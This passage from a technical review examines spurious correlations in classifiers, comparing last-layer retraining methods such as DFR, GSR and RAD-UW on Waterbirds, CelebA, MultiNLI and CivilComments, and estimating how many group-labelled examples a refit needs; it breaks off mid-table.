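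They trained a small network, ResNet-20, from random weights and fitted a linear probe to its features on group-balanced data. The probe's worst-group accuracy, which they call *decoded accuracy*, measures how much information the features contain about the bottom half of the image. At correlations of 95% and 99%, decoded accuracy nearly matched the accuracy of a network trained and tested on the bottom halves alone. At 100%, the networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0% because their predictions matched the top digit whenever the two halves disagreed. Decoded accuracy still remained high on MNIST-MNIST and MNIST-Fashion, but not on MNIST-CIFAR.

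A control experiment casts doubt on the idea that the networks learned about coats and dresses even when they had no use for them. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on only the top halves of the images, then fitted the same kind of probe to their features for the complete images. The probes told 7s from 9s with 92.5% accuracy, coats from dresses with 92.1% and cars from trucks with 61.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Filters that detect the strokes of a 0 presumably also respond to the outline of a coat.

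In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) showed that some features can be decoded even from an untrained network. They built images of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. A linear probe on the network's last convolutional layer could identify either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

Decodability alone therefore doesn't show that a network learned a feature from its task, and the margin over the control is more informative. With correlations of 95% and 99%, the Dominoes networks beat the control networks, which had never seen the bottom half, on all three datasets. At 100%, they beat the control only on MNIST-MNIST, by 99% to 92%, and did about as well as it on the other two.

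ColorMNIST is a harder test in one respect, since both features occupy the same pixels. The label is one of five pairs of digits (0 or 1, 2 or 3, and so on), and the spurious feature is one of five colours. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small convolutional network and measured these worst-group accuracies:

| Training images with the label's usual colour | Ordinary training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
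| No correlation | 94.5% | – |
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

At correlations up to 95%, DFR stays within three points of the network trained without any correlation, even though ordinary training loses more than half of its worst-group accuracy. At 100%, colour alone was enough to fit the training set, so DFR's result probably comes in good part from general-purpose filters, as on Dominoes. DFR does only three points better at 99.5% than at 100%, so the network seems to have learned little about shape from the one image in 200 with an unusual colour.

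### How a spurious feature slows the core feature

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) includes a calculation that suggests why the decline comes so late. Suppose two labels are equally common, a core feature always determines the label, and a spurious feature agrees with the label with probability $\lambda$. Suppose also that part of the network already uses the spurious feature as well as possible, so that this part's score is $\pm\ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$.

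With the logistic loss, each example pulls on the weights in proportion to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label. This probability is $1-\lambda$ for majority examples and $\lambda$ for minority examples. Averaged over the data, the remaining pull towards the core feature is

$$\lambda(1-\lambda)+(1-\lambda)\lambda=2\lambda(1-\lambda).$$

Without the correlation, the pull toward the core feature would be $\tfrac12$, so the spurious feature multiplies the core feature's initial learning speed by $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$. That speed is 64% of normal when $\lambda=0.8$, 19% at 0.95, 4% at 0.99, 2% at 0.995 and zero at 1. Minority examples supply half of the remaining pull, however rare they are.

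The calculation assumes unlimited data. In practice, a network may memorise its few minority examples before it learns what they have in common. Qiu and colleagues tested the idea on strings of bits. Each feature was the parity of certain bits (whether their product is $+1$ or $-1$), and parity gets harder to learn as the number of bits grows. With fresh examples at every step, the network took longer to learn the core feature when the spurious feature was simpler or more strongly correlated, and the delay grew sharply once the correlation passed a threshold. But even at 99% correlation, the network eventually fitted the core feature perfectly. With a limited dataset, slower learning led to worse final performance.

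Their analysis also indicates which feature a network learns first. Let $\Delta_s$ and $\Delta_c$ be the strengths of the learning signals that the spurious and core features would give if each predicted the label perfectly. At the start of training, the spurious feature has the larger gradient when

$$(2\lambda-1)\,\Delta_s>\Delta_c.$$

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derived a condition of the same form for a different data model and an idealised, very wide network. At a correlation of 95%, the spurious feature needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the core feature to lead, while at 75% it must be twice as strong. They also trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and tracked its average scores for landbirds on land, showing it the bird and the background separately. The scores for the backgrounds converged much faster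 than those for the birds.

A network that learns the spurious feature first can still learn the core feature later, and the two phases can overlap. When Qiu and colleagues replaced parity functions with functions that a network can learn in small steps, the network learned both features at the same time.

What happens to the spurious feature afterwards bears directly on the refit. In the bit-string experiments, the hidden units split into two groups, one for each feature, and at high correlations the spurious group survived even after the network had learned the core feature. Let $\gamma_c$ and $\gamma_s$ be the sizes of the scores that the two groups contribute. The average loss is

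$$-\lambda\log\phi(\gamma_c+\gamma_s)-(1-\lambda)\log\phi(\gamma_c-\gamma_s),\qquad \phi(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

For $\gamma_c=0$, the best value of $\gamma_s$ is $\ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$, or 2.94 at $\lambda=0.95$. As $\gamma_c$ grows, the best value falls towards half of that, 1.47. (Qiu and colleagues write that it goes to zero, which doesn't follow from their formula.) On balanced data the best value is zero, as in the earlier two-feature example. In ordinary training, putting some weight on the background therefore still lowers the loss long after the network has learned to recognise birds, but it doesn't when refitting on balanced data.

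This agrees with their observation that refitting the last layer greatly reduces the weight on the spurious units relative to the core ones. However, the bit strings put the two features in separate inputs, and the theory assumes that the network also keeps them separate. The entangled features found by Chew and Wang suggest that the separation is less clean in photographs.

### Features that training suppresses

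Two papers from 2020 reached much more pessimistic conclusions. In one of them, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets with several features of differing complexity. In one dataset, a single straight cut separates the labels along the simplest feature, whereas the labels alternate in five bands along the others. When the simplest feature was scrambled at test time, the networks did no better than guessing, but scrambling all the others at once had no effect. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, even when more of the complex features were added. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later defined simplicity bias rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

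Scrambling shows what a network's predictions depend on, but not what its features contain. As Kirichenko and colleagues point out, Shah and colleagues' Dominoes experiments also used only perfect correlations, the only case in which no training example contradicts the spurious feature. The Dominoes results are therefore compatible with successful last-layer retraining at a 95% correlation.

Hermann and Lampinen did fit probes, and their results are harder to reconcile with the view that only the final layer is at fault. Their inputs were strings of 32 bits. Half of the bits carried an easy feature that a linear classifier could extract, and the other half carried a hard feature that depended on combinations of bits. A five-layer network relied more on the easy feature even when it agreed with the label only 80% of the time and the hard feature agreed 90% of the time. Probes could reliably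 recover the hard feature only when the network was using it for its predictions, and nonlinear probes did little better, so a new final layer could not have repaired the networks that relied on the easy feature.

In a study using images of coloured, textured shapes, training suppressed shape information when colour and shape predicted the label equally well. Colour was almost perfectly decodable after training, but shape was less decodable in some layers than it had been before.

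These cases differ from the usual benchmarks in important ways. The bit-string networks had only 256 training examples and no pretraining, and their hard feature was wrong 10% of the time. In the image experiment, the correlation was perfect. Hermann and Lampinen also tested images where one feature determined the label and another matched it up to 90% of the time. Training always made the determining feature more decodable than in an untrained network, unless it was already at the ceiling. Waterbirds is more like this last case.

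### Noisy labels

A mislabelled or ambiguous example weakens the link between the core feature and the label, and the spurious feature may then be the more reliable of the two in the training data. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, analysed this with a two-layer linear network. In the simplest version, the label is a number $y=c+\varepsilon_c$, where $c$ is the core feature and $\varepsilon_c$ is noise with variance $\eta_c^2$. The spurious feature in training is $s=y+\varepsilon_s$, where $\varepsilon_s$ has variance $\eta_s^2$. The best prediction weights the two by their reliability:

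$$\alpha c+(1-\alpha)s,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\eta_s^2}{\eta_c^2+\eta_s^2}.$$

Now suppose that this mixture is the backbone's only output. In the test data, $s$ has lost its connection with the label and consists of the noise $\varepsilon_s$ alone. A new final layer can divide the output by $\alpha$ to restore $c$ to full strength, but this also multiplies the noise by $(1-\alpha)/\alpha=\eta_c^2/\eta_s^2$. The mean squared error becomes

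$$\eta_c^2+\left(\frac{\eta_c^2}{\eta_s^2}\right)^{2}\eta_s^2=\eta_c^2\left(1+\frac{\eta_c^2}{\eta_s^2}\right),$$

whereas the best possible error is $\eta_c^2$. If the core feature is much less noisy than the spurious one, the refit is nearly optimal. Ye and colleagues proved the same bound for networks with more outputs after long training, provided that $\eta_c<\eta_s$. When the core feature is the noisier one, they proved that the error can remain far above the optimum.

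They tested this by flipping labels in Dominoes, Waterbirds and CelebA, then refitting the final layer on two backbones, one with only ImageNet weights and one that had also trained on the noisy, skewed data. On Dominoes, the extra training raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points when the core feature was less noisy and lowered it by up to 12 points when it was noisier. On Waterbirds, where 5% of the training images have the wrong background, the extra training raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points with clean labels. It already lowered accuracy with 6% of the labels flipped, and with 10% flipped the loss was 5.5 points.

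CelebA fits the theory less well. Ye and colleagues removed some of its images so that gender predicted the wrong label for 6% of the rest, but training still helped slightly when 10% of the labels were flipped. Noise also can't be the only factor, because the network in Hermann and Lampinen's experiment ignored the hard feature even though it was wrong half as often as the easy one. The linear theory leaves out differences in how hard features are to learn.

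Ye and colleagues' remedy, Freeze then Train, protects some of the pretrained features. It compresses them without using the labels, freezes the result as a quarter of the new feature vector, and trains a second copy of the network to supply the rest. With 10% of the Waterbirds labels flipped, worst-group accuracy after the refit was 92.4%, against 87.6% for ordinary training. But freezing all of the features, with no backbone training on Waterbirds, gave 93.1%. On this dataset, the method seems to work mainly because ImageNet pretraining had already produced the features needed for the refit.

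### Pretraining and the size of the dataset

That leaves open how much any backbone learns from the skewed data. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated DFR without ImageNet pretraining, and again with pretraining but no training on the benchmark. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

| ImageNet pretraining | Backbone trained on the benchmark | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 92.9% | 88.3% |
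| No | Yes | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| Yes | No | 88.7% | 73.1% |

Without pretraining, DFR does barely better than guessing on Waterbirds but loses only about three points on CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the difference to dataset size. A network that starts from random weights has to learn everything from the training images, including edges, textures and the shape of a beak. Waterbirds has 4,795 images, 1,113 of which show waterbirds, while CelebA has 162,770. Before the refit, the Waterbirds network had a mean accuracy of 88.0% but a worst-group accuracy of 6.9%, so a few thousand images were evidently enough for it to learn something about backgrounds.

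In the bottom row, a backbone that has never trained on Waterbirds comes within about four points of the full method. Izmailov and colleagues got 94% from a ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, pretrained on the larger ImageNet-22k collection. Training it on Waterbirds raised this only to 94.3%. They note that ImageNet-22k includes many of the same bird species among its labels, and advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning. The background-removal test also started from ImageNet weights, so it shows that ordinary training leaves good bird features intact, but not that training on skewed data produced them.

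CelebA provides better evidence of learning from skewed data, because training on it adds 15 points to the pretrained backbone's result. But it is a fairly easy case, because a network needs hair colour to tell blond women from other women.

### Training method and architecture

If the backbone were the main problem, methods designed for group robustness should produce better backbones. Izmailov and colleagues trained networks by ordinary training, by Group DRO and by two methods that reweight the labels or the groups, then applied DFR to all of them. The table compares ordinary training with Group DRO, which was stopped at its highest worst-group validation accuracy. In FMOW, the task is to identify the type of building or land use in a satellite image, and the groups are regions of the world. The table uses the four-group version of CivilComments.

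| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Ordinary training, then DFR | Group DRO, then DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9% | 90.7% | 91.1% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 44.0% | 90.6% | 89.4% | 91.1% |
| FMOW | 31.4% | 33.1% | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 73.5% | 72.6% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% | 80.4% | 78.8% | 77.3% |

Group DRO beats ordinary training by up to 47 points before the last layer is refit, but afterwards no robust method beats ordinary training by more than 1.7 points on any dataset. DFR also doesn't improve the best Group DRO networks, except on FMOW, where the refitting images come from later years than the training images and so are more like the test images. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Group DRO succeeds mainly by finding a better final layer. But all of the networks were trained on the same skewed images, so the comparison can't rule out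 a weakness that their backbones share.

The choice of network and pretraining made a larger difference. Across 78 networks on Waterbirds and another 78 on CelebA, worst-group accuracy after DFR rose roughly in line with mean accuracy before DFR. The best ConvNeXt results were 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy before DFR was a weaker predictor. On CelebA, the highest value, 51%, came from a ResNet-101 with lower mean accuracy than the best ConvNeXt.

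Regularization mostly affected the final layer. On CelebA, training without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) gave worst-group accuracy about 5 points below the best setting before the refit, but the highest after it. Some kinds of data augmentation, however, damaged the features. Erasing random rectangles from images reduced performance on Waterbirds, perhaps because a rectangle can cover a whole bird but rarely a whole background.

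The learning rate may matter more. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that high learning rates made networks more robust and their last hidden layer more responsive to the core feature, on several synthetic and natural datasets. Refitting the last layer of a network trained at a lower rate might recover much of the difference, because the core feature can be just as decodable when the response to it is weaker. In Kirichenko and colleagues' Waterbirds experiments, tripling the learning rate lowered DFR's result only from 92.9% to 91.9%, but the increase was small and the network was pretrained.

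### Where each view applies

The problem lies only in the final layer when the core feature predicts the label with few errors, some training examples break the spurious association, and the backbone has either suitable pretraining or a large training set. Waterbirds meets these conditions with the help of ImageNet pretraining, and CelebA does so largely because of its size. The number of minority examples needed depends on how hard the core feature is to learn. On ColorMNIST, the learned features got worse somewhere between spurious correlations of 95% and 99.5%, while on Dominoes they were still good at 99%.

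When one of these conditions fails badly enough, the learned features limit how much last-layer retraining can help. This happened with a perfect correlation for cars and trucks, noisy labels for Dominoes and Waterbirds, and a small training set for Hermann and Lampinen's bit strings. In such cases, better pretraining, cleaner labels or more minority examples in the first stage should help more than a better way of refitting the last layer.

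The view that group balance explains the gains applies only once the network has learned the core feature. Balance can't make up for a missing feature, which is why the Waterbirds network without pretraining reached only 53.9% even when its last layer was retrained on perfectly balanced data.

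## How much group-labelled data the refit needs

DFR balances its reweighting set by discarding examples from the larger groups until each is the same size as the smallest. This leaves 532 images on Waterbirds and 728 on CelebA, but finding enough rare examples means checking more images than the set keeps. If a group makes up a fraction $p$ of the data, finding $n$ of its members requires checking about $n/p$ randomly chosen examples.

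The table below applies this formula to the validation sets that Kirichenko and colleagues used, assuming each group makes up the same share of the data as in training. The last column assumes class labels already exist, so annotators only label the spurious feature and can stop labelling a class once they have enough examples with each value of that feature.

| Benchmark | Smallest group | Share of training data | Balanced set | Examples to search | Spurious-feature labels, if classes are known |
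|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 1.17% | 4 × 133 = 532 | 11,400 | 5,300 |
| CelebA | blond man | 0.85% | 4 × 182 = 728 | 21,400 | 3,600 |
| CivilComments (four groups) | toxic, no identity | 4.73% | 4 × 2,111 = 8,444 | 44,600 | 10,600 |
| MultiNLI | entailment, negation | 0.74% | 6 × 613 = 3,678 | 83,100 | 52,700 |

Getting CelebA's 728 balanced images therefore means labelling about 21,000. Having class labels already cuts this to a sixth, because blond men make up 5.7% of the blond people but only 0.85% of everyone. On Waterbirds, a balanced set would require labelling more than twice as many images as the whole training set contains. This is unnecessary only because the benchmark's makers mixed the backgrounds evenly in the validation set. MultiNLI's groups can be labelled with almost no effort, because a program can search for the negation words, even though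 the dataset appears to need the most labelling.

### Fewer examples from the worst group

LaBonte and colleagues tested how much worst-group data the refit needs. They started with a group-balanced subset of half the validation data, then replaced part of the worst group with examples of the same class that lacked its spurious feature. This kept the total size and the class balance constant. On CelebA, the full set had 92 examples from each group. With 25% of the worst-group data, the set had 23 blond men and 161 blond women, and the other two groups were unchanged. On Waterbirds and MultiNLI, they reduced two poorly performing groups together.

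| Worst-group data kept | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 53.5% | 61.1% | 75.3% | 67.3% |
| 12.5% | 63.1% | 72.0% | 75.5% | 67.6% |
| 25% | 73.6% | 78.2% | 75.5% | 67.8% |
| 50% | 83.2% | 83.7% | 75.8% | 67.9% |
| 75% | 86.5% | 87.0% | 76.1% | 68.0% |
| 100% | 90.4% | 88.7% | 76.1% | 68.3% |
| Ordinary training, no refit | 72.4% | 44.1% | 63.8% | 67.4% |

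LaBonte and colleagues write that the first quarter of the worst-group data brings, on average, 67% of the gain over ordinary training, but their figures average 56% across four datasets (7% on Waterbirds, 77% on CelebA, 95% on CivilComments and 44% on MultiNLI). The gain also includes the effect of balancing the classes, which the ordinarily trained networks lacked, so it is not due to the worst-group data alone.

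Measuring from the 2.5% row removes most of that effect. Waterbirds and CelebA then reach a little over half of their gain with 25% of the worst-group data and about 80% of it with 50%. On CivilComments and MultiNLI, accuracy changes by at most one percentage point over the whole range, less than the spread between runs. This is expected for CivilComments, because balancing its classes nearly balances its groups.

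The 100% row also shows how well small balanced sets can do. To keep the total constant, LaBonte and colleagues capped each group at half the size of the smallest group outside the worst ones, which gives about 33 images per group on Waterbirds, or 132 in all. Retraining on these images reached 90.4%, against 92.4% for their version of DFR, which drew balanced batches from all 600 held-out images. On CelebA, retraining on 368 images did at least as well as using balanced batches from 9,934 (88.7% against 87.0%).

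In a separate test, LaBonte and colleagues varied the number of group labels. They compared DFR, which used the labels to refit, with SELF, which used them only to choose settings. With very few labels, SELF kept more of its accuracy than DFR did. The smallest amount was 1% of the usual number, or 6 images for Waterbirds and 99 for CelebA. A random 99 CelebA images would contain about one blond man, so DFR's loss of accuracy is unsurprising. Uselis and Oh also cut the balanced set to 3% or less, but mainly to compare the last layer with earlier ones. Neither experiment establishes how many examples per group are enough.

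### Labels for fitting and labels for choosing settings

Some methods fit weights to group-labelled examples, and nearly all use such examples to choose settings such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty. Methods described as needing few group labels often need them for only one of these two purposes.

| Method | Group labels for fitting | Group labels for choosing settings |
|---|---|---|
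| Group DRO, group-balanced subset | training set | validation set |
| JTT | none | validation set |
| SSA | validation set | validation set |
| DFR (Kirichenko and colleagues) | validation set | validation set |
| DFR (LaBonte and colleagues) | half of validation set | none, with fixed settings |
| SELF | none | half of validation set |
| Class-balanced refit | none | none |

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has group labels should use them to fit a better model, not only to choose settings. Their version of DFR uses half of the validation set to choose the penalty strength, then includes examples from that half in the final refit. LaBonte and colleagues instead fix the penalty in advance. Their results are 1 to 3 points higher than the tuned version's on two benchmarks and 1 to 3 points lower on the other two. DFR can therefore work without labels for choosing settings, whereas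 JTT depends heavily on them.

Choosing settings by worst-group accuracy is also imprecise when the worst group is small. Half of CelebA's validation set has 91 blond men. If the true accuracy on such images is 88%, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.88\times0.12}{91}}\approx 3.4\text{ points}.$$

Comparing two settings on the same 91 images is more precise than this, but differences of a point or two are still mostly noise. LaBonte and colleagues found that SELF still performed well when they used only 1% of the labels to choose its settings. On CelebA, that 1% includes only one blond man, which is hardly enough to guide the choice. This suggests that SELF's settings matter little within the range they tried.

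### Whether equal groups are the best target

Equal group sizes are a convention. Minimising the loss of the worst group is a different problem, and because the loss of a linear layer is convex, it can be rewritten as

$$\min_\theta\max_g L_g(\theta)=\max_{q}\,\min_\theta\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the final layer's weights, $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$, and the group weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The best $q$ puts more weight on groups that are hard to classify, and only by coincidence or symmetry will it be equal for all groups.

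MultiNLI has no such symmetry, and studies differ on which groups are hardest for an ordinarily trained network. LaBonte and colleagues name entailments and "neither" pairs with a negation as the worst groups, but Liu and colleagues' network had its second-lowest accuracy on contradictions without a negation. If that large group is hard for the network, making the groups equal in size could do harm, because it cuts the group's share of the validation data from 28% to 17%.

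In *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025) searched directly for the best weights. Their method, GSR, uses the group-labelled examples to set the weight of each example in a larger set, rather than to fit the final layer. The examples in the larger set need class labels but not group labels.

1. Set aside 10% of the training data and train the backbone on the rest.
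2. Split the group-labelled validation set into a target set and a selection set of equal size.
3. Fit the final layer to the set-aside examples. Each has its own weight $w_i$, and all the weights start equal.
4. Measure each group's loss on the target set and calculate how a small increase in each $w_i$ would change it.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce these losses, with more emphasis on groups whose loss has been high, and return to step 3.
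6. After 50 or 100 rounds, keep the final layer that had the lowest worst-group loss on the selection set.

The calculation in step 4 relies on the fact that the gradient is zero at the minimum. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty, then $\sum_i w_i\nabla\ell_i(\theta)+\lambda\theta=0$. When $w_i$ rises slightly, $\theta$ has to move to restore this balance, and differentiating gives

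$$\frac{d\theta}{dw_i}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\theta),\qquad \frac{dL_g}{dw_i}=-\nabla L_g(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta).$$

Here $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted, penalised loss. The second expression is called an *influence function*. If it is negative, more weight on example $i$ would reduce the loss of group $g$. For a final layer, the calculation is exact and needs little compute or memory, whereas storing $H$ for a whole ResNet-50 would take about 2 petabytes. A version of GSR without the Hessian lost 5.4 points on Waterbirds and 3.8 on MultiNLI.

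GSR uses the same group labels as DFR. Its worst-group accuracy was equal to DFR's on Waterbirds (92.9%), lower on CelebA (87.0% against 88.3%), and higher on MultiNLI (78.5% against 74.7%) and the 16-group version of CivilComments (71.7% against 70.1%). Mean accuracy on MultiNLI fell by 2.3 points. Qiao and colleagues present GSR as a more efficient use of group labels. The results support this for text, where GSR reached higher worst-group accuracy with the same labels, but they don't show that it could match DFR with fewer labels.

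In the best GSR models, the minority groups had gained weight and most of the majority groups with a clear spurious correlation had lost it, but the groups' total weights were not equal. Weights also varied widely within each group. Hill and colleagues cite this work for the more specific claim that MultiNLI needs its majority groups over-represented. The gain on MultiNLI isn't enough to establish that, because GSR fitted its final layer to 20,617 sentence pairs, while DFR's balanced sets have only 3,678. Group DRO and CROIS, which also adjust group weights according to the losses, reach 77% to 78% on MultiNLI, but they too use far more of the majority data than DFR does. Hill and colleagues' own experiment is better evidence, because worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size even though the total amount of data stayed the same. On the image benchmarks, equal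 groups seem close to the best target, since GSR did not improve on them.

### Wrong group labels

*Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) tested refitting with noisy group labels. The refitting data was half of the validation set. The researchers randomly flipped labels of the spurious feature in this data, left the class labels correct, and then balanced the groups according to the noisy labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy when they balanced the groups by discarding examples. Weighting the groups gave similar results.

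| Wrong group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.1% | 86.1% | 80.7% | 73.2% |
| 5% | 91.7% | 84.1% | 80.4% | 68.0% |
| 10% | 92.1% | 83.0% | 81.1% | 65.9% |
| 20% | 92.4% | 78.8% | 81.3% | 65.3% |
| RAD-UW, no group labels in the refit | 92.5% | 83.5% | 81.6% | 68.5% |

A small error rate does so much damage on CelebA because blond women greatly outnumber blond men. Among 91 men and 1,437 women, a 5% error rate turns about 72 women into "men" and leaves 86 of the men correctly labelled. Nearly half of the supposed blond men are then women. In general, if the minority makes up a fraction $m$ of its class and a fraction $p$ of the labels are wrong, its true share of that class after balancing is

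$$\frac12\left[\frac{(1-p)\,m}{m_p}+\frac{p\,m}{1-m_p}\right],\qquad m_p=(1-p)\,m+p\,(1-m).$$

In Stromberg and colleagues' analysis, a minority group's share of its class after balancing falls from one half when the group-label error rate $p$ is 0 to its original share $m$ when $p=\tfrac12$, where balancing has no effect. For entailments with a negation, which are only 2.2% of their class, a 5% error rate lowers the share to 15%. Label errors barely affect results on Waterbirds because its validation backgrounds are already evenly mixed, so $m=\tfrac12$ and the share stays at one half whatever the error rate. A refitting set as skewed as the Waterbirds training data would not have this protection.

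In the ablation by LaBonte and colleagues, the number of blond men and their share fell together. The noise experiment also helps to interpret that result, because label errors reduce the share but hardly change the number. The table compares the two studies at equal shares, with the ablation's accuracies interpolated between its steps.

| Wrong labels | Men's share of blond people | Blond men, noisy labels | Worst-group accuracy | Blond men, ablation | Worst-group accuracy |
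|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 91 | 86.1% | 92 | 88.7% |
| 5% | 27% | 87 | 84.1% | 51 | 84.5% |
| 10% | 19% | 83 | 83.0% | 34 | 81.4% |
| 20% | 11% | 78 | 78.8% | 20 | 76.6% |

In the last row, one set has almost four times as many blond men as the other, but the accuracies differ by only 2 points. The studies trained and fitted their networks differently, so the small difference may be partly due to chance. Still, it suggests that within this range the share of minority examples matters more than their number. If so, someone who finds only 20 or 30 minority examples should discard majority examples, or reduce their weight, until the groups are balanced.

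Stromberg and colleagues' remedy, RAD-UW, refits without group labels. It fits a heavily penalised linear classifier to the frozen features, treats the examples that classifier gets wrong as the minority, and gives them more weight in a second fit. It starts to outperform both kinds of balanced refit at between 5% and 10% label noise on CelebA and MultiNLI, and between 10% and 15% on a set of coloured digits. With clean labels, it trails the better balanced refit by 2.6 points on CelebA and 5.8 on MultiNLI.

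The RAD-UW paper concludes that robustness to wrong group labels requires ignoring group labels altogether. This goes too far, because RAD-UW's settings were chosen on the other half of the validation set, where every group label was correct. Anyone with such a clean set could fit the final layer to it directly. The fixed-penalty version of DFR did this with half of CelebA's validation set and reached 87.0%, compared with 83.5% for RAD-UW.

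Rechecking the labels may take less work than either, because almost all the damage comes from majority examples mislabelled as minority. In the CelebA example, rechecking only the 158 images labelled as blond men, out of 9,934, would remove nearly all of these errors.

It's unclear how common such errors are in practice. Stromberg and colleagues cite a study in which up to 40% of human class labels were wrong and expect similar rates for spurious features, but telling land from water is often easier than naming a species. Real errors also tend to fall on ambiguous cases rather than at random. One of the images GSR weighted most heavily showed a waterbird against a background that mixed land and water. GSR never uses the group labels of the examples it reweights, so errors in those labels do no harm. It also lost little accuracy when up to 40% of the class labels in those examples were flipped,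 as long as the target set was clean.

### A practical estimate

For an image task with a pretrained backbone and a few groups, about 100 examples per group is a reasonable target for the refit. On CelebA, 92 per group did as well as much larger sets, and on Waterbirds about 33 came within 2 points. If the rarest group is 1% of the data, finding 100 members means labelling around 10,000 random examples. If the class labels already exist and the group is 5% of its class, labelling the spurious feature for 2,000 examples of that class should be enough.

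Fixing the settings in advance removes the need for a second labelled set to tune them, but measuring the result still requires fresh examples. With 100 examples from the worst group and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 3 percentage points. The rate of wrong group labels should be well below the minority's share of its class. If the two are equal, half of the examples labelled as minority belong to the majority.

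The figure of 100 could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, because it rests on two image datasets, one type of network and three training runs each. Text may need more. On MultiNLI, refitting on a balanced set with about 306 pairs per group gave 68.3%, against 70.8% when LaBonte and colleagues drew balanced batches from all the held-out data. A team can check whether it has enough labels by refitting on a quarter, a half and all of its balanced examples. If worst-group accuracy on separate data still rises clearly between the half and the full set, more labels are likely to help.

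## How to fit the final layer on a small set

A ResNet-50 passes 2,048 features to its final layer, but DFR's balanced set for Waterbirds has only 532 images. Requiring a score of exactly $+1$ on every waterbird and $-1$ on every landbird gives 532 equations in 2,049 unknowns (the weights and $b$). These equations normally have infinitely many solutions, even if the labels are random, so a perfect fit is no evidence that a classifier relies on the bird. Some classifiers that fit perfectly rely on the bird, while others rely on chance patterns in those 532 images, and the fitting procedure determines which one the engineer gets.

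CelebA has a similar ratio, with 2.8 features per image in the balanced set against 3.8 for Waterbirds. The ratio is less of a problem on the text benchmarks, where BERT produces 768 features, or about 0.2 per example on MultiNLI and 0.1 on the four-group version of CivilComments.

### Penalties and averaging

An L1 penalty, $\lambda\sum_j|w_j|$, grows at the same rate as a weight moves away from zero, however small the weight is. If a feature barely lowers the loss, giving it any weight would add more to the penalty than it takes off the loss, so its weight goes to zero. An L2 penalty, $\lambda\sum_j w_j^2$, grows very slowly near zero, so it tends to shrink weights without removing them.

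When Kirichenko and colleagues left out the L1 penalty, DFR's worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. They used an L2 penalty of fixed strength in experiments with tens of thousands of images, and none with 1.2 million images.

LaBonte and colleagues found their fixed L2 penalty about as good as an L1 penalty. This doesn't contradict the ablation, because they trained the layer by gradient descent in small batches, and they believe an L1 penalty doesn't produce zeros under that procedure. Each step moves a weight towards zero by a fixed amount, so a small weight usually overshoots zero. Kirichenko and colleagues used a standard logistic regression solver, which can set weights to exactly zero.

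Hill and colleagues used no explicit penalty, and their refits still worked. Plain gradient descent itself limits the weights. Every update adds a combination of the stored feature vectors to $w$, so 532 images can change it along at most 532 independent directions in its 2,048-dimensional space. Stopping after a limited number of steps also keeps the weights small. The learning rate and the number of steps therefore still affect robustness when there is no penalty.

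Averaging DFR's repeated fits also helps. On CelebA, a single fit reached 85% and the average of three reached 88.6%, but more fits added little. Every draw contains the same 182 blond men, so averaging can't reduce the noise from having so few of them. But each draw uses only 182 of the 8,535 non-blond women, so ten draws can use up to 1,820. Averaging helped less on Waterbirds, where both waterbird groups have 133 images and only the landbirds change between draws.

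### Discarding or upweighting

Averaging recovers some of the data that balancing by subsampling discards. The alternative is to keep every example and give those in small groups more weight. Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods*, proved that the two approaches are equivalent with unlimited data. Suppose there are $G$ groups, group $g$ makes up a share $\pi_g$ of the data, and its average loss is $L_g$. If each of its examples gets the weight $1/(G\pi_g)$, the total loss is

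$$\sum_g \pi_g\cdot\frac{1}{G\pi_g}\,L_g(\theta)=\frac1G\sum_g L_g(\theta),$$

which is also the loss on data with equal groups. This holds for any loss function and any distribution of features.

The two approaches differ when data is limited, because upweighting uses more examples. The table shows worst-group accuracies for final layers refit on real features. Welfert and colleagues weighted the loss, while LaBonte and colleagues sampled the groups equally often, which on average has the same effect as weighting.

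| Study | Benchmark | Unbalanced refit | Discarding examples | Weighting or equal draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfert and colleagues | Waterbirds | 85.5% | 90.1% | 90.0% |
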